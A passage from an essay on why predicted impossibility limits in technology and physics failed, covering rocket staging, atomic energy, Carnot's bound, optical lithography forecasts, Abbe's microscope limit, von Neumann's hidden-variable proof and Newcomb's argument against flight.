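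That is a design limit, and staging removes it. A large rocket carries a smaller one and drops away when its fuel is spent, so the smaller rocket doesn't have to accelerate the empty tanks. Under the same assumptions, two stages that each supply half the speed need about 63 kilograms at launch for each kilogram of payload, and three equal stages need about 44. Goddard had patented a step-rocket in 1914, according to Gizmodo's *How Robert Goddard Almost Killed Space Flight*, and he flew the first liquid-fuel rocket in March 1926, the year of Bickerton's proof. *Dawn of the Space Age* (Harper, 1946) described the lower stage to general readers as a "carrier" that would come back to earth by parachute.

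Not everyone in 1926 shared Bickerton's view. Evening Post's *Trip to the Moon* (1926) quotes the London *Observer* as allowing that a rocket might theoretically reach the Moon. The Soviet probe Luna 2 did so in 1959. It took several hundred tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen to deliver about half a ton, and most of that propellant, as Clarke pointed out, "never got very far from Russia". Engineers had spent decades on engines, tanks and guidance, but they had not needed a fuel with ten times the energy of nitroglycerine. Counting the fuel and the payload separately removes Bickerton's obstacle. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) dates Tsiolkovskiy's calculation, which did this, to 41 years before any rocket reached space.

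Shortly after the Second World War, Time's *Interplanetary Travel* still claimed that chemical fuels could barely power a spaceship even in theory. It cited an estimate that a 100-ton ship would need nearly 8,000 tons of gasoline and liquid oxygen, and suggested atomic energy instead. Every spacecraft has nonetheless left the ground on chemical fuel. Atomic energy had itself just proved possible, despite a much better argument against it than Bickerton's.

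### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Bickerton's best-known pupil was Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. Physicists already knew from radioactivity that atoms held far more energy than any chemical fuel, and some hoped to use it. The Evening Post's *Illimitable Power* (1921) reports that a Professor Richardson told the British Association, host of Britain's main public science meeting, that controlled atomic energy would be an "illimitable supply of power". A later newspaper item, *The Power of the Atom*, describes Rutherford as doubtful about this.

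Hopes rose again in 1932, when John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei with a beam of fast protons. Scientific American's *Atomic Energy—is it Nearer?* said the news might have "inestimable significance" for the world.

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford warned the British Association in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atomic transmutations were "the merest moonshine", according to *Nature*'s account of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933). The London *Times* reported his reason the next day. He said a single collision might release far more energy than the proton had brought, but on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way.

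Cockcroft and Walton's experiment was far from breaking even. Physicists measure such energies in electronvolts, the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt. When a proton with 250,000 electronvolts split a lithium nucleus, the fragments had about 17 million, some 70 times as much. But only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus. A nucleus is a tiny target, it repels protons because both have a positive charge, and most protons lost their energy to the electrons in the lithium before they could reach a nucleus. The experimenters therefore put in roughly 15 million times as much energy as they got out.

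Rutherford's energy accounting was right, and it still holds for a proton beam fired at a block of lithium. But he wrongly extended it to atomic transmutations in general, at least in the words *Nature* printed. Shorter reports dropped the little qualification that *Nature* had printed. A telegraphed summary in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) said experiments had proved the hopes of atomic power "to be moonshine", though no experiment had tested every way of releasing atomic energy.

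The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, would provide another way. *Atomic Transmutation* said it was certain to become "a very powerful weapon of research". A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it, and it can travel through solid matter until a nucleus absorbs it. But physicists could make free neutrons only by bombarding a target with charged particles, so they still faced Rutherford's problem.

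### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the *Times* report and later said it set him thinking. He realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could supply its own neutrons. He applied for a British patent on the idea in 1934.

The arithmetic is simple. Let *k* be the average number of further reactions that the neutrons from one reaction cause. One initial reaction then leads, in total, to

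1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

reactions, provided that *k* is less than 1. Rutherford's accounting corresponds to *k* = 0, where every reaction needs a new particle from the experimenter. At *k* = 0.99, each initial reaction leads to a hundred. At *k* = 1 the reaction sustains itself until the fuel runs low, and the cost of the first neutron no longer matters.

Szilard had found a gap in the argument, but he did not know whether any real reaction could exploit it. He suspected that beryllium, and later indium, would work, but neither did. The answer came from Berlin in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process called fission. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts,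 and a neutron with a small fraction of one electronvolt can trigger it.

To be a useful source of energy, fission also had to sustain itself. In early 1939, groups in Paris and New York found that each fission releases between two and three neutrons on average, which could split more nuclei. But most of these neutrons could easily be lost, because less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that slow neutrons split readily, and the rest absorbs many of them. Enrico Fermi and Szilard planned to place lumps of uranium inside a large stack of graphite, which would slow the neutrons and make them much more likely to split the right isotope.

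On 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech, Fermi's team in Chicago brought such a stack to a *k* of about 1.0006. The operators could control the reaction because a small share of the neutrons, under one per cent, emerge seconds after the fission that produces them, which slows its growth. The stack ran at half a watt. A reactor in Idaho first produced useful electricity in 1951, initially enough for four light bulbs.

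The new mechanism did not violate conservation of energy. The fragments and neutrons together weigh about a thousandth less than the uranium and the neutron that split it, and the lost mass accounts for the energy. Rutherford's opponents were also lucky, because uranium could not have sustained a chain reaction if fission had released fewer than one neutron on average. Rutherford's remark might then look like good judgment today. Nobody in 1933 could have settled the question by calculation. The effort to get power by fusing light nuclei is still unfinished.

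### Carnot's bound

Heat engines, which turn heat into work, face a different kind of limit. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the best possible performance of such an engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works, not on its design or on whether it uses steam or air. Carnot wrongly thought heat was an indestructible fluid, but around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson derived his conclusion without that assumption.

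A modern derivation takes a few lines. An engine draws heat *Q*hot from a source at temperature *T*hot, turns part of it into work *W*, and gives up the remainder, *Q*cold, to surroundings at temperature *T*cold. Energy conservation requires that

*W* = *Q*hot − *Q*cold.

On this evidence alone, an engine could turn all of its heat into work. The second law of thermodynamics forbids it. A quantity called entropy can never decrease overall, and a body at temperature *T* loses entropy *Q*/*T* when it gives up heat *Q* and gains as much when it receives it. The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much entropy as the source loses:

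*Q*cold/*T*cold ≥ *Q*hot/*T*hot.

Combining the two gives the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work,

*W*/*Q*hot ≤ 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot,

with both temperatures in kelvin, counted from absolute zero. The same law rules out the machine in Marletto's example that would lift a weight by cooling water. An engine that beat Carnot's bound could drive a perfect engine in reverse, as a refrigerator, and together they would make heat flow from cold to hot with no outside help.

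The table shows how engines have done against the bound, taking the surroundings to be at 27 °C, or 300 kelvin. Efficiencies are approximate.

| Engine | Hottest temperature | Carnot's bound | Efficiency achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's steam engine, 1712 | 100 °C | 20% | 1% or less |
| Watt's steam engine, 1780s | 100 °C | 20% | 3% |
| Gas turbine at Neuchâtel, Switzerland, 1939 | 540 °C | 63% | 17% |
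| Modern coal-fired steam plant | 600 °C | 66% | 45% |
| Modern combined-cycle gas plant | 1,600 °C | 84% | above 60% |

The first big improvement came from wasting less heat. Thomas Newcomen's engine sprayed cold water into the cylinder to condense the steam, so each new charge of steam had to heat the metal again. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot. Both engines ran on steam at about 100 °C and had the same efficiency bound of 20 per cent, but Watt's got closer to it.

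After that, engineers had to raise the temperature as well, since no engine working between 100 °C and 27 °C can be more than 20 per cent efficient. Stronger boilers and better steels allowed hotter steam at higher pressure. In the newest gas turbines, the gas reaching the first blades is hotter than the melting point of the metal they are made of. The blades withstand this because they have ceramic coatings and are cooled by air flowing through internal channels. A high temperature alone does not make an engine efficient, however. The Neuchâtel turbine ran nearly as hot as a modern coal plant but used about three-quarters of its output to drive its own compressor.

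In a combined-cycle plant, a gas turbine converts about 42 per cent of the fuel's energy into work, and its exhaust, at around 600 °C, is hot enough to make steam for a second turbine. If the steam turbine converts 35 per cent of the remaining energy, the plant's overall efficiency is about 62 per cent. The best plants reach 63 or 64 per cent by the industry's usual convention, which does not count the heat that leaves in the exhaust's water vapour as part of the fuel's energy.

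Efficiency rose more than sixtyfold from Newcomen's engine to the best of these plants. Hotter operation raised the bound about fourfold, from 20 to 84 per cent. The rest of the gain, a factor of about fifteen, came from getting closer to the bound, from about a twentieth of it to three-quarters. There is little room left to get closer. Heat flows into an engine only from something hotter, and every such difference in temperature wastes some of the work the heat could have done. An engine that reached the bound would have to take in heat with no temperature difference, so it would run infinitely slowly.

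### Why fuel cells escape it

Carnot's bound applies to devices that turn heat into work. A fuel cell combines hydrogen and oxygen without burning them. The hydrogen gives up electrons on one side of the cell, and these do useful work as they travel through an outside circuit to rejoin the reaction on the other side. Since the fuel's energy does not have to become heat first, the cell's temperature does not limit its efficiency in the way Carnot described.

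The second law of thermodynamics still limits how much of hydrogen's energy a fuel cell can turn into electricity. Two grams of hydrogen reacting with oxygen at 25 °C release 286 kilojoules. The liquid water that forms has less entropy than the two gases had, so the cell must pass at least 49 kilojoules of heat to its surroundings to offset the decrease. That leaves at most 237 kilojoules, or 83 per cent, as electricity.

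Many hydrogen fuel cells run at about 80 °C. A heat engine working between that temperature and surroundings at 27 °C could be at most 15 per cent efficient, yet working fuel cells reach about 50 per cent. Applying Carnot's formula to fuel cells would be a mistake much like Rutherford's, because it would treat a correct limit on one way of releasing energy as a limit on every way.

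## Why did the predicted limit of chip printing keep moving?

Chip makers use light to print circuits, and from 1977 onwards experts kept predicting that light would soon reach the limit of how finely it could print them. They calculated the limit from a correct formula, but chip makers repeatedly went past it. Rebecca Henderson, who studied technological change at MIT, tried to explain why in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994). She collected the research costs and sales of every development project in the printing-equipment industry from 1962, when work on the first commercial machine began, to 1986. She interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior design engineer of each project where she could, and asked people who knew the events to correct her draft histories. She also compared the experts' predictions with what the machines later achieved.

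### How light prints a circuit

In optical lithography, a chip maker coats a slice of silicon, called a wafer, with a chemical that changes when light strikes it. Light passes through a patterned template, called a mask, and lenses or mirrors project the pattern onto the coating. A developing solution washes away the exposed parts, and the remaining coating serves as a stencil for the next step, such as etching. In the early 1990s, a chip needed up to twenty of these rounds, each lined up precisely with the one before.

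Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so the main measure of a chip-printing machine is the smallest feature it can print. Machines in the late 1960s cost a few thousand dollars and printed features 10 to 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. By 1994 a production machine cost two to three million dollars and could print lines well under one micrometre wide.

No lens can reproduce arbitrarily fine detail, because light spreads out as it passes through a narrow opening. The finer the pattern on the mask, the wider the angles at which the light leaves it, and light that misses the lens cannot contribute to the image. The formula is

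smallest feature = *k* × *λ* / *NA*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA* is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. ASML's *Pushing k1 further*, from the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, describes *k* as "a collection of everything else" that can sharpen the image. It depends on the chemistry of the coating, the design of the mask, the direction of the light and how well the factory controls the process.

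### The forecast of 1.44 micrometres

In the late 1970s the machines used light of 436 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and had an aperture of about 0.167. Experts took *k* to be about 1, which gave a smallest feature of 2.6 micrometres. They thought wavelengths below about 240 nanometres would be hard to use and expected neither the aperture nor *k* to improve much, so the formula gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres. Hardin's *Lasers in lithography* puts the 1970s scientific consensus at a similar figure, 1.25 micrometres. For anything finer, the industry expected to switch to X-rays or electron beams before the end of the 1980s. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

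The experts had a good reason to rule out larger apertures. A wafer is never perfectly flat or perfectly placed, so the image has to stay sharp for some distance above and below the intended surface. This distance, the depth of focus, is roughly

0.5 × *λ* / *NA*².

When *k* is 1, dividing the depth of focus by the smallest feature gives 0.5/*NA*, whatever the wavelength. Chip makers of the time wanted a depth at least three times the smallest feature, which meant an aperture of no more than 0.167. A larger aperture would have produced a finer image that the factory could not keep in focus. Designers also found it very difficult to raise the aperture above 0.167 in the leading machines from 1974 to 1980, which formed their images with curved mirrors.

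From 1978 manufacturers sold machines with glass lenses instead, which could have larger apertures. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon entered the industry in the early 1980s and made a series of advances in lens design that their Western rivals took years to match. Meanwhile, chip makers put more and more work into keeping the wafer in focus. By 1994 the most advanced factories could work with a depth of focus equal to the smallest feature, which by the same arithmetic allows an aperture of 0.5. With 240-nanometre light, the limit became 0.48 micrometres. The depth of focus had shrunk even faster than the features, from 7.8 micrometres on the machines of the late 1970s to 0.48.

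Better coatings and tighter process control also reduced *k*, to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 or less in laboratories. With *k* at 0.5, the same light and lens can print features of 0.24 micrometres. By the time Henderson wrote, experts had moved their predicted limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected the most advanced factories to replace light within three or four years.

Henderson argues that engineers who had spent years improving one kind of machine took its lenses, its coatings and their customers' habits for granted, and so mistook current performance for an absolute limit. The assumptions she identifies reproduce the experts' number, though it is less clear how aware the experts were of making them. She adds that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because they lead people to invest in the rival technology. If X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could have cited the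 formula as proof that light had reached its physical limit.

### Below 0.2 micrometres

Chipmakers soon passed the limit of 0.2 micrometres too. *Optical lithography to 2000 and beyond* (Burggraaf, 1999) reported that optical lithography would outlast the latest predictions of its end. A few years later the trade journalist Hank Hogan wrote that factories were routinely printing lines less than 0.2 micrometres wide, mostly using lasers with a wavelength of 248 nanometres, and had begun to move to 193 nanometres.

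In 2005 manufacturers introduced immersion machines, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Microscopists had used the same technique for years. The aperture equals the sine of the steepest angle at which light reaches the wafer, multiplied by the refractive index of the material the light passes through. It therefore cannot exceed 1 in air, but with water the immersion machines reached 1.35.

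Immersion also proved a more optimistic forecast wrong. Tony Yen of the industry consortium Sematech had told Hogan that lasers at 157 nanometres would be the state of the art by the end of 2005. But 193-nanometre light has a wavelength of about 134 nanometres in water. Immersion therefore let chipmakers use existing lasers to print finer features than the planned 157-nanometre machines could, and no market developed for those machines.

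There is nonetheless a real bound on *k*. Suppose that the mask is a row of evenly spaced lines, and that the distance from one line to the next, the pitch, is *p* when measured on the wafer. The lines split the light into separate beams, and the sines of the angles of neighbouring beams differ by *λ*/*p*. A single beam would light the wafer evenly, so the lens must bring at least two of them together to form any pattern. From one edge to the other, the lens can handle a range of sines of 2*NA* (in water, the refractive index scales both quantities equally). Therefore

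*λ*/*p* ≤ 2*NA*, or *p* ≥ *λ*/(2*NA*).

If lines and gaps are equally wide, each line is half the pitch, or at least *λ*/(4*NA*), so *k* cannot be less than 0.25. ASML, which writes the formula as *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, also gives 0.25 as the physical limit. Reaching it requires light that strikes the mask at an angle, so that the two beams enter the lens at opposite edges. For immersion machines, the limit corresponds to a line width of 36 nanometres, and chip makers have printed lines within about 10% of that.

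Chip makers then printed patterns denser than the formula's limit by exposing the wafer more than once. Eli Yablonovitch, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hogan that people had misread the formula, which limits how closely lines can be packed but not how thin each line can be. In 2001, Michael Fritze at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made an isolated line 9 nanometres wide with 248-nanometre light. A chip maker can therefore print every other line, make those lines thin, and print the rest in the gaps. Yablonovitch regarded this double exposure as equivalent to halving the wavelength.

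A coating that adds up the light from two exposures would record the same blur as it would from one, so chip makers usually etch the first set of lines into the material underneath, apply a new coating and then print the second set. Yen objected that the extra masks were expensive and that the extra exposures would slow production. He was right about the cost, but chip makers paid it for years, and on some layers they used four rounds of printing and etching where one had once been enough.

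### Extreme ultraviolet light

The alternative was to use light of a much shorter wavelength, about 13.5 nanometres in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors. Each mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections.

The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). In the early 2000s Sematech aimed to first use EUV in production in 2007, though Yen thought this might slip to 2008 or 2009. In *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, Pease (2005) called it irrational to keep pursuing EUV, because a new technology had to be ten times better than an established one to displace it. He saw no prospect of anything displacing optical lithography within a decade.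 That forecast held, since chip makers began using EUV for mass production only around 2019, but EUV is now standard for the densest layers of advanced chips.

The table applies the formula to each stage. The last three rows use the lowest possible *k*, so they give limits that factories can approach but not beat with a single exposure.

| Stage | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | *k* | Smallest feature (nm) |
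|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 | 0.167 | 1 | 2,610 |
| Limit forecast in the late 1970s | 240 | 0.167 | 1 | 1,440 |
| Larger lenses | 240 | 0.50 | 1 | 480 |
| Larger lenses and *k* as in laboratories by 1994 | 240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 240 |
| Immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 0.25 | 36 |
| First EUV production machines | 13.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 10 |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 6 |

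High NA machines are the newest EUV machines and have a larger aperture. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was using them for some layers of a mass-produced processor. Intel had also qualified its older EUV machines for the same layers, so the announcement shows that the new machines work in a factory but does not yet show that any chip needs them. By September, ten High NA machines were running at four customers, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026).

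Cost is again the main obstacle. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* reported in July that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC considered High NA too expensive. Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Jumps Premarket As Intel Takes Early Lead* reported that by September TSMC was planning to use it in mass production from 2030, and Samsung in memory chips by 2028. With today's masks, a High NA machine covers only half the usual area in one exposure, so a large chip has to be stitched together from two exposures. ASML and TSMC hope to have larger masks ready for production by 2033.

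Hutcheson (2026) reports in *Are there no more wavelengths?* that people at a lithography conference were asking whether EUV was the last wavelength. If it is, a single exposure can improve only through the aperture and *k*. The aperture cannot exceed 1 in a vacuum, so the formula gives a bound of 3.4 nanometres, about fourteen times the distance between neighbouring atoms in silicon. Multiple exposures could print smaller features at greater expense, although the energy that chips use may limit them first.

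### Did the shorter wavelengths win after all?

The experts of the 1970s could claim they were right, since printing the finest circuits now requires radiation close to X-rays. Researchers originally called 13.5-nanometre light "soft X-rays". According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a manager at Bell Labs proposed the name "extreme ultraviolet" (EUV) around 1993 because others were sceptical of the technology and the new name sounded like the deep ultraviolet already in use. According to Bits&Chips' *The prehistory of EUV*, "soft X-ray" and "extreme ultraviolet" cover roughly the same wavelengths, and Pease still called EUV a form of X-ray lithography in 2005.

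That defence holds for the direction of the forecast, but not for the feature size or the date. Light of 193 nanometres later printed features about forty times smaller than the supposed limit, and EUV reached mass production some thirty years after X-rays were due to take over. EUV also differed from the technology the experts had in mind. Early X-ray machines had no lens and cast the shadow of a full-size mask onto the wafer, and the industry abandoned them around 2000.

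A more serious objection is that Henderson counts every machine from 436 to 193 nanometres as "optical", so the technology's long life is partly a result of how it is defined. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, avoid this by treating each change of wavelength or machine design as a new generation. They studied the ten new generations that reached the market between 1972 and 2009, using sales data and interviews with 32 industry experts, and measured how long each took to outsell the one it was meant to replace.

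By one count, shorter wavelengths often replaced longer ones, but slowly. Machines using 365-nanometre light took seven years to overtake those using 436, because lenses for the older light kept improving for six of those years. The move from 365 to 248 took eleven years. The new wavelength needed coatings with a different chemistry, and in the meantime a new kind of mask reduced the smallest feature at 365 nanometres from 0.5 to 0.35 micrometres. The mask put the light from neighbouring openings half a wave out of step, so it cancelled between them and left a sharper dark line. Immersion lithography spread much faster because manufacturers could reuse existing masks and coatings.

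Electron beams, X-rays and 157-nanometre light never became the main way to print chips. Adner and Kapoor blame the failure of X-rays largely on the lack of suitable masks and coatings, and criticise Henderson for attributing it purely to the progress of optical machines. This is a little unfair, because she also describes the fragile masks and costly X-ray sources. But the criticism matters for forecasting, since an old technology may survive only because its rival isn't ready. A weakness of Adner and Kapoor's own scheme is that it judges how much room an old technology had to improve by how much it later improved, which nobody could have measured in advance.

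Until EUV, most of the progress came from the two quantities in the formula that the experts had held fixed, the aperture and *k*. The smallest feature shrank nearly seventyfold between the late 1970s and the best immersion machines, which reached a *k* of about 0.27. The shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of 2.3, the larger aperture for a factor of 8 and the smaller *k* for a factor of almost 4.

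Henderson is therefore right that the forecast limit depended on components, customers and supporting technologies, but she goes too far if she means that physics sets no limit for a given kind of machine. A machine that uses 436-nanometre light, a lens in air and a single exposure cannot print evenly spaced lines narrower than 109 nanometres. Anyone could have calculated this in 1977 and seen that optical printing could still improve twenty-four-fold over the machines of the day, though not how long that would take or what it would cost.

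### Abbe's limit in the microscope

The physics behind the bound was already a century old. In 1873 Ernst Abbe, a German physicist who designed microscopes for Carl Zeiss, concluded that a microscope cannot separate details closer together than

*d* = *λ*/(2*NA*),

the same expression as for the pitch of lines on a chip. For green light of 550 nanometres and a very good lens with an aperture of 1.4, this is about 200 nanometres. Bacteria are large enough to see at that resolution, but most viruses and all single proteins are too small. Electron microscopes got round the limit in the 1930s with a much shorter wavelength, but the specimen normally has to sit in a vacuum, which rules out watching living cells.

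Abbe's argument assumes that neighbouring details send out their light at the same time, so that their blurred images overlap. Biologists often label cells with fluorescent molecules, which glow when light of the right colour strikes them, and these molecules can be switched on and off. In 1994 Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed following the beam that makes the molecules glow with a second, ring-shaped beam that stops them glowing everywhere except near its centre. Neither beam is focused more sharply than Abbe allowed, but the spot that still glows is smaller than either. Its width is roughly

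*d* = *λ* / (2*NA* √(1 + *I*/*I*ₛ)),

where *I* is the strength of the second beam and *I*ₛ is the strength at which it suppresses about half of the glow. If *I* is 99 times *I*ₛ, the resolution improves tenfold, to about 20 nanometres. The microscope scans this spot across the cell to build up a picture.

In 2006, Eric Betzig, Harald Hess and colleagues took another route, switching on so few molecules at a time that their blurs did not overlap. Each blur was still over 200 nanometres wide, but its centre could be located far more precisely. If a blur has a standard deviation of 100 nanometres and the camera collects *N* photons from the molecule, the error in its position is about 100/√*N* nanometres, or 5 nanometres for 400 photons. The team recorded each set of molecules until it stopped glowing, switched on another set, and combined thousands of these pictures into one.

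Hell and Betzig shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with William Moerner, who was the first to detect single molecules by the light they absorb. Abbe's calculation still holds for details that shine at the same time. Hell's and Betzig's methods record close neighbours at different times, much as chip makers print alternate lines in separate rounds. This makes the methods slower, and Betzig's first images took hours to make.

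## Why have arguments for impossibility failed?

Biologists got past Abbe's limit without finding any mistake in his calculation. An impossibility argument runs from premises, often unstated, to the conclusion that nobody can perform a task. If the reasoning is valid and somebody performs the task anyway, at least one premise was false. It is hard to work out beforehand which premise that might be.

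In *No-Go Theorems* (2021), the philosopher Radin Dardashti studies the most rigorous arguments of this kind, which physicists call no-go theorems. He concludes that even a valid proof leaves open whether to give up the goal or one of the proof's assumptions.

### Von Neumann's proof and Hermann's objection

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of results. A coin toss looks random too, but someone who knew every detail of the throw and the air could in principle predict the result. Some physicists hoped that quantum systems had similar hidden variables, unknown properties that settle each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what most physicists took for a proof that hidden variables were impossible. According to *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate* (Del Santo, 2026), the search for hidden-variable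 theories then all but stopped for over a decade, partly because of von Neumann's authority.

Dardashti divides a no-go result into five parts. The last column shows one way to apply his scheme to von Neumann's proof, which he does not analyse in detail.

| Part | Meaning | In von Neumann's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (*G*) | What the theorem seems to rule out | A theory in which hidden variables settle every result |
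| Physical assumptions (*P*) | Claims about the world used in the derivation | The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages |
| Mathematical structure (*M*) | The mathematical objects that stand for physical things | An operator for each measurable quantity |
| Framework (*F*) | The setting: pure mathematics, a particular theory or a general model | A general model of measurements on large groups of systems |
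| Background assumptions (*B*) | Well-supported claims from outside the derivation | The confirmed predictions of quantum mechanics |

The theorem shows that the five conflict. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", it establishes only that

¬*G* ∨ ¬*P* ∨ ¬*M* ∨ ¬*F* ∨ ¬*B*.

People tend to give up the goal, because nobody has achieved it yet and the other four look like established physics.

*Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) explains that the flaw in von Neumann's argument was its assumption about averages. For example, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. Let *X* and *Y* be the spins along two perpendicular axes. No experiment can measure both at once. To measure the quantity that quantum mechanics assigns to *X* + *Y*, a physicist turns the apparatus to the direction halfway between the axes and multiplies the result by √2, which gives about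 +1.41 or −1.41.

The averages add up correctly. If every electron starts with *X* = +1, then *Y* averages 0, so *X* + *Y* should average 1. In the halfway direction, about 85 per cent of the electrons give +1.41 and the rest give −1.41, which averages to 1.

If hidden variables exist, then in a group of electrons that all have the same ones, every electron gives the same result, and the average is that result. If averages must add within this group too, then +1.41 or −1.41 has to be the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1. Such a sum can only be −2, 0 or 2, so hidden variables seem impossible.

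Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, objected in 1935 that von Neumann had not justified adding averages within such groups. Quantum mechanics implies this only for groups of electrons with the same quantum state, and those groups could include electrons with many different hidden variables. Assuming that averages also add within each smaller group means assuming that hidden variables make no difference, which was the point at issue. Her objection went almost unnoticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory, and in 1966 John Bell made the same objection as Hermann without knowing of her work.

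Dieks (2018) disputes this account in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, arguing that von Neumann used the addition of averages to define the sum of two quantities that nobody can measure together. On this reading, the proof shows only that a hidden-variable theory cannot represent every quantity by an operator as quantum mechanics does. Von Neumann also called it an exaggeration to say that causality was finished. Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann's other assumptions already define the sum, by adding the operators, so the claim about averages is a real assumption and can be false. They and Dieks disagree about whether to give up *M* or *P*, but on either view the proof does not refute *G*. Von Neumann encouraged the stronger reading, though, by writing that there was "no reason and no excuse" to go on talking about causality in nature.

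In 1964 Bell also proved a narrower theorem, which rules out hidden-variable theories in which no influence travels faster than light. Experiments have supported it. Bohm's theory is not ruled out because it allows faster-than-light influences.

### When the mathematics is too narrow

In 1943 the mathematician Edmund Whittaker gave a simpler argument against hidden variables. A photon whose polarisation makes an angle *φ* with a polarising filter passes through with probability cos²*φ*. If each photon carried a hidden instruction, either "pass" or "stop", the share that will pass would be settled once the photons were in flight. But an experimenter can still change that share by turning the filter. Whittaker concluded that no hidden instruction could explain the result.

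Erwin Schrödinger drafted a reply but never published it, and Del Santo has now done so. Schrödinger gave each photon a hidden number *λ*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the photon pass if *λ* is at least sin²*φ*. The share that passes is then 1 − sin²*φ*, or cos²*φ*. At 30 degrees, photons pass if their number is at least 0.25, and at 60 degrees if it is at least 0.75. Whittaker had ruled out a hidden variable with two values and concluded that no hidden variable would work. Schrödinger wanted to show that this argument against determinism failed, although he did not favour determinism himself.

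Dardashti's main example comes from particle physics. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, under several assumptions, that the symmetries of space and time cannot be combined with the internal symmetries of particles except in a trivial way, and most physicists stopped trying. In the early 1970s three groups of researchers combined them in what is now called supersymmetry. They used a more general kind of algebra than the theorem covered, one that mathematicians had described in the mid-1950s. The groups had other aims, and none of their first papers mentioned the theorem. Nobody has found evidence of supersymmetry in nature, but the theorem had seemed to rule it out mathematically.

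Dardashti therefore recommends reading a no-go theorem, at first, as a "go theorem", a list of premises that researchers could try to change. If the alternatives to those premises also fail, the case against the goal becomes stronger. This is good advice, but the premises are rarely equally doubtful. If the reasoning is valid, the probability that the goal is achievable is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Five premises that each have a 1 per cent chance of being false give the goal at most a 5 per cent chance of being achievable. If one of them instead has a 30 per cent chance of being false, the maximum rises to 34 per cent, and that premise is the one to examine.

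### Newcomb's flying machine

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, made an argument against large flying machines that he considered close to a demonstration. He compared two machines of the same design, one twice as long, wide and thick as the other. The larger machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the weight. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and "carry nothing heavier than an insect".

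Newcomb repeated the argument in a magazine article, which Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, and reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He now thought it had been proved, as fully as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces would carry people long distances through the air. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after the article appeared.

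Newcomb's law of size is correct, but lift also depends on speed. At a given wing angle, lift is proportional to *Sv*², where *S* is the wing area and *v* the speed. For a machine of length *L*, weight grows as *L*³ and wing area as *L*², so lift keeps up with weight if *v*² grows in proportion to *L*. A machine twice as long has to fly about 41 per cent faster, which takes a more powerful engine. A fully loaded Boeing 747 puts about a hundred times as much weight on each square metre of wing as the Wrights' machine did.

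Newcomb explains in the same article that a slightly tilted plane can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. He worried that the pilot could never stop, because a machine that slowed down would fall "a dead mass". But the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had already made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s and landed safely after nearly all of them.

He also conceded that his law applies only to machines built on the same model, which makes it a limit on design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could change the model so that it amounted to many small machines joined together, and Newcomb agreed.

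His list of known means was also too short. He wrote of machines driven by electricity or steam, although petrol engines were already powering cars. In 1901 he had asked for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. The Wrights' aircraft flew with about 47 square metres of wing, rather than 400, and got its stiffness from a wooden frame braced with wire and covered in cloth. It weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot.

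Newcomb suggested that flight might resemble trisecting an angle, an ancient problem that mathematicians had proved insoluble. But the proof covers only a compass and an unmarked ruler, and Greek mathematicians already knew how to trisect any angle using a ruler with two marks on it. In 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's verdict.

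### Bethe, Peierls and the neutrino

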